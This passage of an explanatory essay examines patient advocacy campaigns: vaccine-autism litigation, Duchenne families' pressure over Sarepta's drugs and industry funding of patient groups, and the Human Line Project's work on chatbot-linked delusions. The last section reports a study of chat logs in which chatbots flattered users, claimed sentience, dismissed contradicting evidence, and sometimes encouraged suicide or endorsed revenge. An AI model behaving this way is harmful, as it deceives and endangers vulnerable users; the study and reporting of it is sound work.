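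The court had shown some willingness to blame vaccines. In 1993 Hastings found that the rubella vaccine could cause lasting joint disease under certain conditions. Seventy families then settled for compensation, and 10 more won rulings. Hastings also gave the autism families plenty of opportunity to make their case. Government agencies handed over about 218,000 pages of documents, and 19 expert witnesses testified at the thimerosal hearings.

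The litigation also led to stimulated reporting in VAERS, like that seen with Essure. In *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source*, Goodman and Nordin (2006) found that many of the system's autism reports, and most of those mentioning thimerosal, were connected with lawsuits or compensation claims.

### Why parents believed it

Children usually get their first MMR vaccine soon after their first birthday. Parents often notice the signs of autism in the following year, when a child doesn't start to talk or loses words. Around 2002, about one American child in 152 had autism, or roughly 26,000 of the children born each year. If their parents first noticed something at a random point in the second year of life, about 1,000 families a year would notice it within two weeks of any given vaccination by chance, enough to fill several support groups.

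The King case shows how easily this happens. On 25 October 1999 the boy's doctor recorded that he had no language, although he had used single words before, and recommended an assessment for autism. Four days later the boy received three vaccines. If the two appointments had been in the opposite order, his records would have shown the first sign of autism four days after vaccination.

Doctors also told parents that vaccines were to blame. Hastings concluded that those doctors were "quite wrong", but he thought the parents were sincere and understood why they had believed the doctors. A support group can strengthen such a belief, because parents whose children became autistic without a recent vaccination, or stayed well after being vaccinated, have less reason to join.

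### What it cost

In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles later returned. In the United States, a record 3.6% of children starting kindergarten in 2024–25 had an exemption from a required vaccine, up from 3.3% the year before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS revives childhood vaccine task force*. The autism claim does not fully explain the rise in US exemptions, because the COVID-19 pandemic also turned many people against vaccine requirements.

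The harm to research is harder to measure. The first large studies were worth doing, because the claim was serious and millions of children received the vaccines. Later studies mostly confirmed the earlier findings, and used time and autism funding that could have gone towards finding real causes or helping autistic people.

The compensation fund paid much of the legal bill because it covers reasonable lawyers' fees even when a family loses. From 2011 to 2014, when the court dismissed thousands of claims, the fund paid lawyers about $28 million for dismissed cases. The total includes claims of every kind, but autism claims probably account for most of it.

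### US policy in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founder of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, became US health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In November his department replaced a CDC web page stating that vaccines do not cause autism with one that described the studies behind that statement as flawed.

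In January 2026 the CDC approved a new childhood vaccine schedule that federal officials had written without the committee. It no longer recommended rotavirus and flu vaccines for every child and left the decision to parents and doctors. On 16 March a federal court suspended the schedule and the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's new advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). The government appealed, and in May President Trump issued an order calling the proposed changes a "guiding resource" for federal agencies.

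The committee has been stalled since then. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes a conference talk in which Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said the committee could not meet or consider an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. Kennedy's department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

The compensation programme may change too. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries to US* (2026) reports that in March a group allied with Kennedy asked him to add more than 300 injuries to the programme's table, which lists 47, and threatened to sue if he did not start the process. Legal scholars replied that the petition's evidence fell far short of justifying this, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy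 Jr* (2026). KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* reports that Kennedy has also suggested adding autism to the table, or widening its definitions of brain injury so that autism cases could qualify.

In *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Peter Grossi estimates that covering only the most severe autism would cost the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) more than $30 billion a year. The programme's fund holds $4.7 billion. Grossi opposes adding autism, but even if his estimate is several times too high, the programme could not pay for long. Families with injuries that vaccines did cause would then have to compete for what was left or go back to suing manufacturers.

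In October the department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The clinic could help people whom other doctors have dismissed. The payments may reduce underreporting, but they will make new report totals hard to compare with old ones.

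### Telling the campaigns apart early

The parents in all three campaigns were sincere, and the largest campaign was the one whose claim was false, so officials could not judge the claims by the parents' conviction or numbers. In 2006 the programme's advisers ranked types of evidence, with laboratory findings at the top, controlled studies below them, and databases such as VAERS near the bottom, just above individual case reports. The polio parents had evidence from the top of this ranking, while the autism parents relied mostly on evidence from the bottom.

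But this test would have been unfair to the pertussis parents, who had no laboratory evidence either way in 1982. Their case was unresolved, and the sensible response was to compensate families, work on a milder vaccine and keep looking for the cause, which is roughly what officials did.

Officials could have asked the autism campaigners at the start how soon after vaccination symptoms should appear, at what dose, and what they would expect to see in a country that had stopped using thimerosal. Denmark had stopped seven years before the United States, and it kept national records of both vaccinations and diagnoses. The Danish results appeared in October 2003, after most of the surge in vaccine court claims. If someone had commissioned the study in 1999, some parents might have seen the results before they hired a lawyer.

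## Duchenne families, drug approval and industry money

Parents of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, have mostly campaigned for access to drugs, whereas the parents who blamed vaccines for their children's injuries wanted products replaced or withdrawn. Duchenne parents asked the FDA to approve drugs that its own scientists doubted, and to protect access to one of them after patients died. An access campaign is organized pressure to make or keep a product available, often despite concerns about safety or evidence. Drug companies benefit from such campaigns and often fund the groups that run them.

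### Why families accept high risks

Duchenne affects about one boy in 5,000. Boys with the disease can't make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres when they contract, so their muscles waste away. They typically have trouble walking by age five and need a wheelchair in their early teens, according to Steinbrook (2025) in *Outrage of the Month*. The disease also weakens the heart and the breathing muscles, and it often kills patients in their twenties or thirties.

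Steroids slow the decline caused by Duchenne but don't stop it. If parents wait five years for a conclusive trial, their son may lose the ability to walk in that time, and no drug is likely to restore muscle he has already lost. A risk of death that would be unacceptable for a headache pill may therefore be reasonable for these families, but only if the drug has a fair chance of working.

### Eteplirsen and the trial of 12 boys

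Sarepta Therapeutics, a company in Massachusetts, developed eteplirsen for the roughly 13% of Duchenne patients who have a suitable mutation. The dystrophin gene has 79 sections called exons. A cell copies them, joins the copies together and reads the result three letters at a time to build the protein. If some exons are missing and the number of missing letters is not a multiple of three, the cell misreads everything after the gap and can't finish the protein. Eteplirsen makes the cell skip exon 51 as well, which brings the number of missing letters to a multiple of three and lets the cell make a shortened dystrophin. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, naturally make a shortened dystrophin that partly works, so researchers had good reason to try this.

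The main trial of eteplirsen had only 12 boys. For 24 weeks, eight received the drug and four received a placebo, and then all 12 took the drug. Sarepta (2026) still lists side effects from those 24 weeks, such as balance problems in 38% of the treated boys (three of the eight). It warns that rates from so few patients may not reflect those seen in practice.

After the placebo group ended, Sarepta compared the 12 boys with untreated boys in Italian and Belgian records. After three years, the treated boys could walk over 150 metres further in six minutes than the untreated boys. That would be a large benefit if eteplirsen caused it. But the distance a boy walks depends partly on how hard he tries, and these boys and their parents knew they were getting the drug. Duchenne also progresses at different speeds, so a dozen boys might do unusually well by chance.

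Sarepta could also seek accelerated approval, a route to market that AIDS activists had helped bring about. The surrogate endpoint was the amount of dystrophin in muscle samples. Early results were based on the number of fibres with any detectable dystrophin, which made the increase look large. When researchers measured the total amount instead, boys who had taken eteplirsen for about three and a half years averaged 0.93% of the normal level. FDA reviewers cited expert estimates that patients might need around 10% for a clear benefit.

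### The hearing and the decision

On 25 April 2016, an FDA advisory panel met to consider eteplirsen. Hundreds of people came, and more than 50 spoke over several hours, nearly all in favour of approval. Parents described sons who could still walk or feed themselves at ages when many boys with Duchenne could not. The parents knew better than the panel how much a small loss of strength matters in daily life, but they could not know how their sons would have done without the drug.

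The panel voted 7 to 6 that the dystrophin evidence did not meet the standard for accelerated approval. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the trial had not shown eteplirsen to be effective.

Sarepta then supplied muscle samples from a later study. In 12 patients, average dystrophin nearly tripled over 48 weeks, but only from 0.16% of normal to 0.44%.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen in September 2016 over the objections of the scientists who had reviewed it. She argued that even a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help, and that the law allowed flexibility for such a severe disease. Ellis Unger, one of the senior reviewers, appealed to the FDA commissioner. He feared that approval would give families false hope and encourage other companies to apply with equally weak evidence. The commissioner let Woodcock's decision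 stand. Chemistry World's *FDA's first Duchenne drug approval reveals schism* says the approval came amid pressure from patients' families and a dispute within the FDA over "patient-focused drug development".

It's hard to say how much the families' testimony mattered. The panel voted against the drug after hearing it, and Woodcock said the data justified approval. But the families had been lobbying officials for years before the hearing, and because the vote was 7 to 6, an official who wanted to approve the drug could reasonably say the experts were divided.

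### Ten years without an answer

The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that eteplirsen helped patients. The trial enrolled 160 people. The first joined in July 2020, nearly four years after approval, and the trial finished on 7 September 2026, according to DataLookout's copy of its registry record, *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*. Sarepta had not published the results by early December.

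The trial compares the approved weekly dose of eteplirsen, 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with doses of 100 and 200 milligrams per kilogram. If boys on the higher doses do clearly better, that will be good evidence that the drug works at those doses. If all the groups do equally well, the trial won't show whether any dose works, because it has no placebo group. Even success at 200 milligrams would not show that the approved dose has done much for the people who have been taking it for up to ten years.

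In another study, listed in the EU Clinical Trials Register, researchers treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, but they did not assign treatment at random, and everyone knew who was getting it.

Individual successes can't settle the question either. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy is bucking* (October 2026) profiled Billy Ellsworth, who was still going to hospital for eteplirsen infusions and doing better than expected. The drug may be the reason, but some patients decline slowly without it, and a newspaper is more likely to profile a patient who declines slowly than one who took eteplirsen and declined as expected.

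The best evidence so far comes from two similar drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which make the cell skip exons 53 and 45 respectively. The FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, again because they increased dystrophin. In their confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, 225 boys aged 6 to 13 received either one of the drugs or a placebo for 96 weeks. Sarepta (2025) reported that the treated boys' speed at climbing four steps declined by 0.05 steps per second less than the placebo group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.309). A rough calculation from those figures gives a 95% range from about 0.05 in favour of the placebo to 0.15 in favour of the drugs, so the trial didn't settle whether the drugs work.

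Sarepta blames the COVID-19 pandemic for the result. When it left out the 57 boys whose treatment overlapped with the pandemic, the difference rose to 0.11 steps per second, which it calls clinically meaningful but which was still not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.09). The overall difference was so much smaller that the treated boys among those 57 must have done no better than the boys on the placebo, and probably a little worse. The pandemic might explain that by disrupting treatment and tests, but leaving out a quarter of the participants to get a better result is risky. Sarepta had also changed the trial's main measure from a six-minute walk to stair climbing less than a year earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial*.

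The company also cites studies of ordinary patients in which people on its drugs kept walking for years longer and lived longer. These studies were not randomized, and families who manage to get a very expensive drug may also have better doctors, better insurance or sons in better health.

Sarepta has nevertheless applied for full approval of both drugs. The FDA's target date for a decision is 28 February 2027, according to Sarepta's *A Letter to the Duchenne Community* (2026). If the FDA refuses, it could take them off the market, as BioSpace reported in *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*. Duchenne UK, a British charity, notes that none of the three exon-skipping drugs is approved in Britain. The three drugs brought in $965.6 million in the United States and elsewhere in 2025, according to Sarepta (2026).

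In *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial for Exon 45 & 53 Skipping* (2025), Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, the best-known American group of Duchenne families, told its members plainly that the trial had missed its main goal. In March 2026, the group praised the FDA for its "appropriate regulatory flexibility" in letting Sarepta apply (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2026). The group's founder, Pat Furlong, made a similar comment in a Sarepta press release.

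### Elevidys

Sarepta's other Duchenne product, Elevidys, is a gene therapy that costs more than $3 million. A single infusion delivers a harmless virus carrying a gene that lets muscle cells make a very short version of dystrophin. Unlike a weekly drug, which a patient can stop taking after a bad reaction, the virus can't be removed once it has been infused.

The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023, at first only for boys aged four and five who could walk. Results from the confirmatory trial came out that October. The trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven, using a 34-point scale of abilities such as standing, jumping and getting up from the floor. After a year, the treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did somewhat better on secondary measures, such as how quickly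 they got up from the floor. In June 2024, the FDA extended the approval to most patients aged four and over, including those who could not walk. Steinbrook, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that a senior official overruled agency staff both times.

By June 2025, two teenage boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys. Sarepta then stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. In July the company disclosed that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure. He had a different muscle disease and had received a different Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus. By then, the FDA had asked for Elevidys to carry a boxed warning about liver injury, as Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025) told families on 17 July.

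On Friday 18 July, the FDA's leaders met Sarepta and asked it to stop all shipments that day. The company refused, saying it had no new safety signals among patients who could walk, according to Axios' *Drugmaker refuses FDA request to pull gene therapy*. The following Monday, it agreed to pause shipments.

On 28 July, ten days after requesting the pause, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of the pause, resigned the next day but returned within two weeks. Steinbrook says the agency "caved" to public pressure, including from the Wall Street Journal's editorial page and the right-wing influencer Laura Loomer. The FDA's one new piece of information was its conclusion that the June death of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys was unrelated to the product. This was a reason not to count his death as a fourth,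 but it didn't make the other three less worrying.

It wasn't clear that Elevidys was safe for boys who could walk. More than 900 people had received it by then. Even if 700 of them could walk and none of those 700 had died of liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as about one death in 230. Some families would accept that risk for a treatment that kept their sons walking for several more years, but the placebo-controlled trial had not shown that Elevidys did this.

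In November 2025, the FDA added a boxed warning to Elevidys and restricted it to patients aged four and over who can walk, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD gene therapy staves off disease three years after treatment*. Sales fell to $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years.

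Sarepta is now testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, makes the treatment safer for patients who cannot walk. The study will include about 25 of these patients, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026), and Sarepta expects results in early 2027. That is enough people to see whether sirolimus reduces common signs of liver injury, but far too few to show that deaths have become rare.

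Sarepta also reported in January 2026 that boys from the confirmatory trial had declined more slowly over three years than untreated boys. The trial no longer had a placebo group, because the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year. Sarepta took the untreated boys from other studies and gave more weight to those who most resembled the treated boys in age, height, steroid use and physical ability, as Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026) explained to members. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Clinical Trials Arena called the positive impact dubious.

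### What the families wanted

Duchenne families were divided. Reports of trouble after Elevidys infusions had been appearing on social media for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sarepta’s Duchenne Therapy Sparked Fears Even Before FDA’s Order* (2025). At least one patient advocate was worried that neither the company nor the FDA was saying much about them. A well-organized group of families was well placed to collect those reports, as the Essure women had done, and to press for an answer before the FDA acted.

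In its *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy called the prospect of a halt "profoundly upsetting" and promised to protect access and demand transparency. These aims can conflict, because full information about injuries might lead the FDA to restrict access. The update mentions families who had fought for the treatment, those whose sons had received it and those still waiting. A boy who has had his only infusion has little to gain from continued sales and a lot to gain from research on long-term harm, while a boy on the waiting list may soon become too weak to qualify.

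The best argument for the families is that they should be free to make this choice. They live with the disease and bear the consequences of a mistake in either direction, whereas officials tend to get more blame for a drug that kills than for a delay. An outsider has no obvious standing to tell a 15-year-old who is losing the use of his arms that a risk is too high for him.

But families need good information to make the choice, and a company has less reason to produce it once it can sell the drug. The choice also affects other people when an insurer or taxpayers pay. If an insurer spends $3 million on one infusion that may not work, it can't spend that money on other patients.

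The families have also produced useful evidence. In 2014, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy and university researchers published a survey of 119 caregivers. It described imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks, and asked caregivers to pick the best and worst feature of each. The answers let the researchers estimate how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Caregivers cared most about slowing or stopping the muscle weakness, and would accept a serious risk for it even if their child did not live longer. The survey is much better evidence of what families want than a hearing, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody has to travel. But the sample is still self-selected, and knowing how families would weigh a benefit doesn't help establish whether a particular drug provides it.

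The group also led the drafting of advice on testing Duchenne drugs, which it gave to the FDA in 2014. The FDA later issued its own advice. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026) says its current work includes research funding, support for trials, "shaping regulatory pathways" and expanding access. In 2017, it gave $2.2 million towards early research on the treatment that became Elevidys. A group that has helped fund research on a drug may find it hard to judge that drug impartially, wherever the rest of its money comes from.

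### How much money the industry gives

*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, mostly from Europe and North America. In studies that surveyed patient and consumer organizations, the median share reporting industry funding was 62%. In studies that checked organizations' websites, the median was 75%. Results varied widely, and one study found that more than 80% of groups took no money from drug companies. Other studies looked only at large organizations, so the medians may not apply to small support groups.

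Most patient groups don't depend on industry money. In a national survey of American patient organizations, 67% received industry funding, but only about 12% got more than half their income from it.

Three of the studies covered people who spoke for patients or consumers at FDA drug reviews. In two of them, 19% and 25% of these people had financial ties to the industry. In the third, on cancer drugs, 30% of speakers disclosed such ties. In the study that found 19%, only 7 of the 61 conflicts involved the company whose drug was under review, and the other 54 involved its competitors. Someone with financial ties to a competitor might have a reason to oppose the drug, so a count of ties doesn't show whether they encourage support or opposition.

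Disclosure is poor. Among organizations known to receive industry money, a median of 29% acknowledged it on their websites. One study identified 13% of board members as current or former industry executives using the groups' websites, and 54% using LinkedIn.

### Whether money changes what groups say

The most direct evidence comes from FDA meetings on painkillers and anaesthetics between 2009 and 2017. The odds of supporting approval were about six times as high for speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest as for those who did not. The difference in the share who supported approval may be smaller than this suggests. If 80% of speakers without conflicts supported approval, six times the odds would mean that about 96% of those with conflicts did. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 28.6.

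Other studies disagree on whether industry money affects organizations' views. In one study, every organization that took industry money gave biased information about breast cancer screening, while those that took none questioned the value of screening. But a Canadian study found no link between groups' funding and their views on whether provincial governments should pay for drugs. Khabsa and colleagues conclude that the effect remains unclear.

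Companies may fund people who already agree with them, so even a strong link between funding and support would not show that the money changed anyone's opinion. For example, if 60 families want a drug approved, 40 don't, and one in ten on each side can afford to attend the hearing, the panel hears six speakers for the drug and four against. If the company pays for 20 more supporters to travel, the panel hears 26 for and four against. Every speaker with a financial tie then supports the drug, compared with 60% of the others, even though nobody has changed their mind.

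Something similar probably explains much of the painkiller result. Of the 22 appearances in which speakers disclosed a conflict, 17 involved travel or other meeting expenses, and a paid trip is unlikely to persuade a parent that a drug works. The panel still gets a misleading impression of what patients think. OpenAI's funding of a child-safety coalition raises the same question.

It is also unclear whether drug company money influenced the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large American charity. Drug companies supplied about three quarters of its donations from 2006 to 2008, or $23 million. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) reports that NAMI opposed boxed warnings that antidepressants could cause suicide. The companies that sold antidepressants wanted to avoid these warnings, but people with no company money also worried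 that the warnings would scare depressed patients away from treatment. In the trials that led to the first warning, about 4% of children and teenagers on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and none of them killed themselves. NAMI might have opposed the warnings without the companies' money, but it would have struggled to convince anyone of that, especially since it had refused for years to give details of its funding.

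Funding looks more like control when a group could not survive without it. The American Pain Foundation, which got 90% of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies, played down the risks of opioid painkillers and supported their manufacturers in court. It shut down in 2012 after a US Senate committee asked about its finances.

Capture, the bending of a group's agenda towards a funder's interests, can also affect what the group chooses not to do. In Quebec, Coalition Priorité Cancer successfully lobbied against a recommendation that the province not pay for three lung cancer drugs. It received 60% to 65% of its budget from drug companies, including the makers of all three. It repeatedly pressed insurers to pay for cancer drugs, but the review found no evidence that it ever asked manufacturers to cut prices. Its campaigns may all have been sincere, but its members would also have benefited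 from lower prices.

### Safeguards

Britain and France have public databases of drug companies' payments to patient groups. When Khabsa and colleagues wrote in 2019, the United States had no official equivalent, although journalists at Kaiser Health News had built an unofficial one. Federal law requires companies to report payments to doctors, and several researchers want to extend it to cover payments to patient groups. The FDA encouraged but did not require speakers at its hearings to disclose their financial ties.

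Relying on patient groups to disclose their sponsorships has not worked well. In two studies, only about a quarter of the sponsorships that groups disclosed exactly matched the companies' own reports. Legally requiring companies to disclose what they pay seems better, since they already keep records of it and there are fewer companies than groups to check.

Goldberg, cited by Akl and Khamis, argues that disclosure is ineffective at best and probably harmful, and that it would be better to keep the parties apart. Disclosure also does little to balance the hearing. A panel that knows the company paid for 20 speakers can discount what they say, but it still won't hear from opponents who couldn't afford to come. Public travel funding for people on either side would address that more directly.

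Patient groups and companies that work on rare diseases have drawn up guidelines for each other. They recommend that a group take money from several companies, keep company representatives off its board and refuse to promote products. Ideally, the money should be unrestricted or pay for something the group proposed. But in a survey of policymakers and cancer groups in Europe, respondents preferred companies to pay for particular projects and disliked funding for a group's running costs. Project money lets companies choose which projects happen, while a group that uses company money for salaries and rent can become afraid of losing it.

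Few groups have adopted such rules. A median of 26% had a policy on dealing with industry, and 3% said they refused its money. Taking money from several companies is also hard when only a few make drugs for a disease, as with Duchenne. Public funding would avoid the problem, but a group that relied on it might become reluctant to criticize the government, including the regulator.

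## The Human Line Project and delusions linked to chatbots

Unlike the Duchenne families, people who became delusional while talking to a chatbot had no long-established organizations and no disease that doctors knew how to diagnose when Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the Human Line Project in March 2025. A relative of Brisson's had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily. Brisson launched the group while the relative was still there, according to Patriquin in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*.

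### From an online form to a support group

Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and asked people to fill in a Google form. He wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten replies, which described a total of six deaths or hospitalizations, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, was one of the first members. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over many later conversations, ChatGPT told him that he was creating new mathematics that could break encryption. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them. He became less certain of the discovery when nobody responded, and stopped believing in it after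 Google's Gemini chatbot told him it was impossible. Brooks says he had no history of mental illness.

Brooks told his story to the New York Times. A man in upstate New York, whom NPR calls James, read it while he was trying to use a $900 computer to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI. He recognized himself in it within a few paragraphs and joined the group.

The group soon outgrew its Reddit chat and moved to Discord, a messaging service. NPR puts its membership at about 200, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* at about 400. Some members are recovering from delusions and others are relatives or friends. AI enthusiasts trolled the early meetings, so the group now vets people before letting them in. About 20 people attend each weekly meeting, according to The Hustle. Supporters use a method called LEAP, which relies on empathy and finding points of agreement and is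 also used with other kinds of psychosis. The moderators tell members that the group can't replace therapy.

James says he values other members' disagreement because ChatGPT almost never disagreed with him. But some members who have recently stopped believing in their chatbot still talk about it with reverence, which upsets those who have lost a spouse or parent to one.

The project is "self-funded", according to The Hustle, so it doesn't have the problem of patient groups that depend on drug companies. But Brooks, its first employee, is suing OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in showing that ChatGPT caused his delusions. Many of the Essure campaigners had a similar interest in showing that their implants had harmed them.

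### The group's case counts

By March 2026 the group had collected stories from 22 countries. They included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalizations and six arrests, according to Guardian figures quoted by Irish Tech News. Around the same time, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that the group had helped 357 people. A BBC investigation put the number of documented cases at 414, according to Audience Intelligence. Most of the stories involve ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, but some involve Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok.

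Like the long COVID patients' survey, these counts come from a self-selected sample, so they can't show how often chatbot use ends badly. Even the share of serious cases depends on how the group recruits. In Brisson's first week, there were six deaths or hospitalizations among ten replies. If the 357 people are roughly the same ones whose stories the Guardian counted, deaths and hospitalizations later made up at most 29%. Brisson had begun by looking for stories like his relative's, and people with milder experiences probably came forward after the publicity, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots had become safer.

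The group's moderators have encouraged that publicity by inviting journalists and researchers to meet members who wanted to talk. In November 2025 Brooks and six other plaintiffs sued OpenAI, with help from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. Each news story or lawsuit is likely to prompt more people to report cases, so a rising total is weak evidence that the problem is growing.

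### The Stanford study of chat logs

The group's most valuable contribution to research so far has been its members' chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Brisson says his group referred 12 of the 19, according to The Logic. The researchers found the rest through a survey, word of mouth and journalists.

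The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. One of the users died by suicide, and nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character it was playing. Another decided to tell space agencies about a method of seeing into the future.

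Nobody could read and label so many messages by hand, so the researchers used a language model:

1. They read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or labels for things a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is conscious. They later reduced these to 28.
2. For each code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash model read a message along with the three before it, and gave a score from 0 to 10 for how well the code fitted.
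3. The researchers usually counted a code as present if the score was at least 7. For codes about self-harm and violence, they required at least 9.
4. They checked the model's work on 560 messages, each of which three people had labelled without seeing the model's answer.

The model agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.566. A similar measure of agreement among the raters was 0.613, so the model did nearly as well as another person would have.

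However, the model's mistakes were mostly in marking codes as present when they were not. In the randomly selected half of the 560 messages, it marked the code as present 49 times, compared with 25 for the human majority. The study's percentages may therefore be about twice as high as they should be on average, though the error varies by code. Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, with a kappa of only 0.08.

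Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. These counts are more reliable than the others, but they leave out any such messages that the model didn't flag.

### What the chatbots wrote

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one of six kinds of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). One of the six is summarizing what the user has just said, as a good listener might, so the figure sounds worse than it is. More worryingly, in 37.5% of their messages the chatbots claimed that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. One user showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims to be sentient, and it dismissed them.

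The model labeled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or suggesting sentience, and such messages appeared in all but one of the logs. At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues don't treat this link as proof that affection causes longer use. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to declare their love.

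The chatbots replied inconsistently to people in crisis. A reply could fall into more than one category, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's text also gives 17% for encouraging violence, but this looks like a mix-up with the figure for discouraging it. The percentages are based on few messages, and 9.9% is only about seven exchanges. Still, a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide in any of them. One user, who thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, talked about killing its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it after that.

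### What the study can't show

The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. That makes sense for a study of what delusional conversations look like, but it means all 19 logs contain delusional thinking because the researchers selected for it. They also left out eight logs in other languages. Only four participants gave their age and sex, so the study can't show who is most at risk.

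A few heavy users also supplied most of the messages. One person's log makes up 31% of them, and two people's logs make up 48%. The researchers averaged some results across participants, which reduces this problem, but 19 people are too few to represent everyone who becomes delusional while using a chatbot.

The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. If chatbots also tell other heavy users that their ideas have grand significance in 35% of messages, this flattery can't explain much about why these 19 people became delusional and the others didn't. If the figure for other heavy users is 5%, flattery may be an important cause, or the chatbots may be responding to users who already have grandiose ideas. The study can't distinguish these possibilities. Moore and colleagues also say that nobody should use their codes to decide whether a conversation is delusional.

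A study by Amandeep Jutla and colleagues compared messages rather than people. They gave ChatGPT both psychotic and ordinary statements. Jutla told the Daily Tribune (2026) that the chatbot was "overwhelmingly more likely" to respond inappropriately to the psychotic ones. This is good evidence of a fault in the product, but it doesn't show how often the fault makes someone ill.

The logs have a big advantage over surveys such as those of the long COVID patients because they don't rely on memory. Members of the Human Line Project spent a lot of time reading each other's transcripts in the early days, which may have led them to describe their experiences in similar ways, but it couldn't change what the chatbot had written months earlier.

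OpenAI helped fund the study with a gift, and OpenAI and Google gave the researchers free use of their models. Jared Moore, the lead author, had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. This support gives little reason to doubt the results, since the funders' interests conflict and the researchers have published their codes and software.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on volunteers

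Psychiatrists record what patients tell them, whether or not the patients have heard of a support group. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched case notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is probably an undercount, because a psychiatrist who doesn't ask about chatbots may never hear about them. All 38 were already psychiatric patients, so the notes provide little evidence about people who were well before they started using a chatbot.

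OpenAI estimates that many more people, 0.07% of weekly users, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million users NPR cites. But OpenAI bases this estimate on conversations, not medical examinations.

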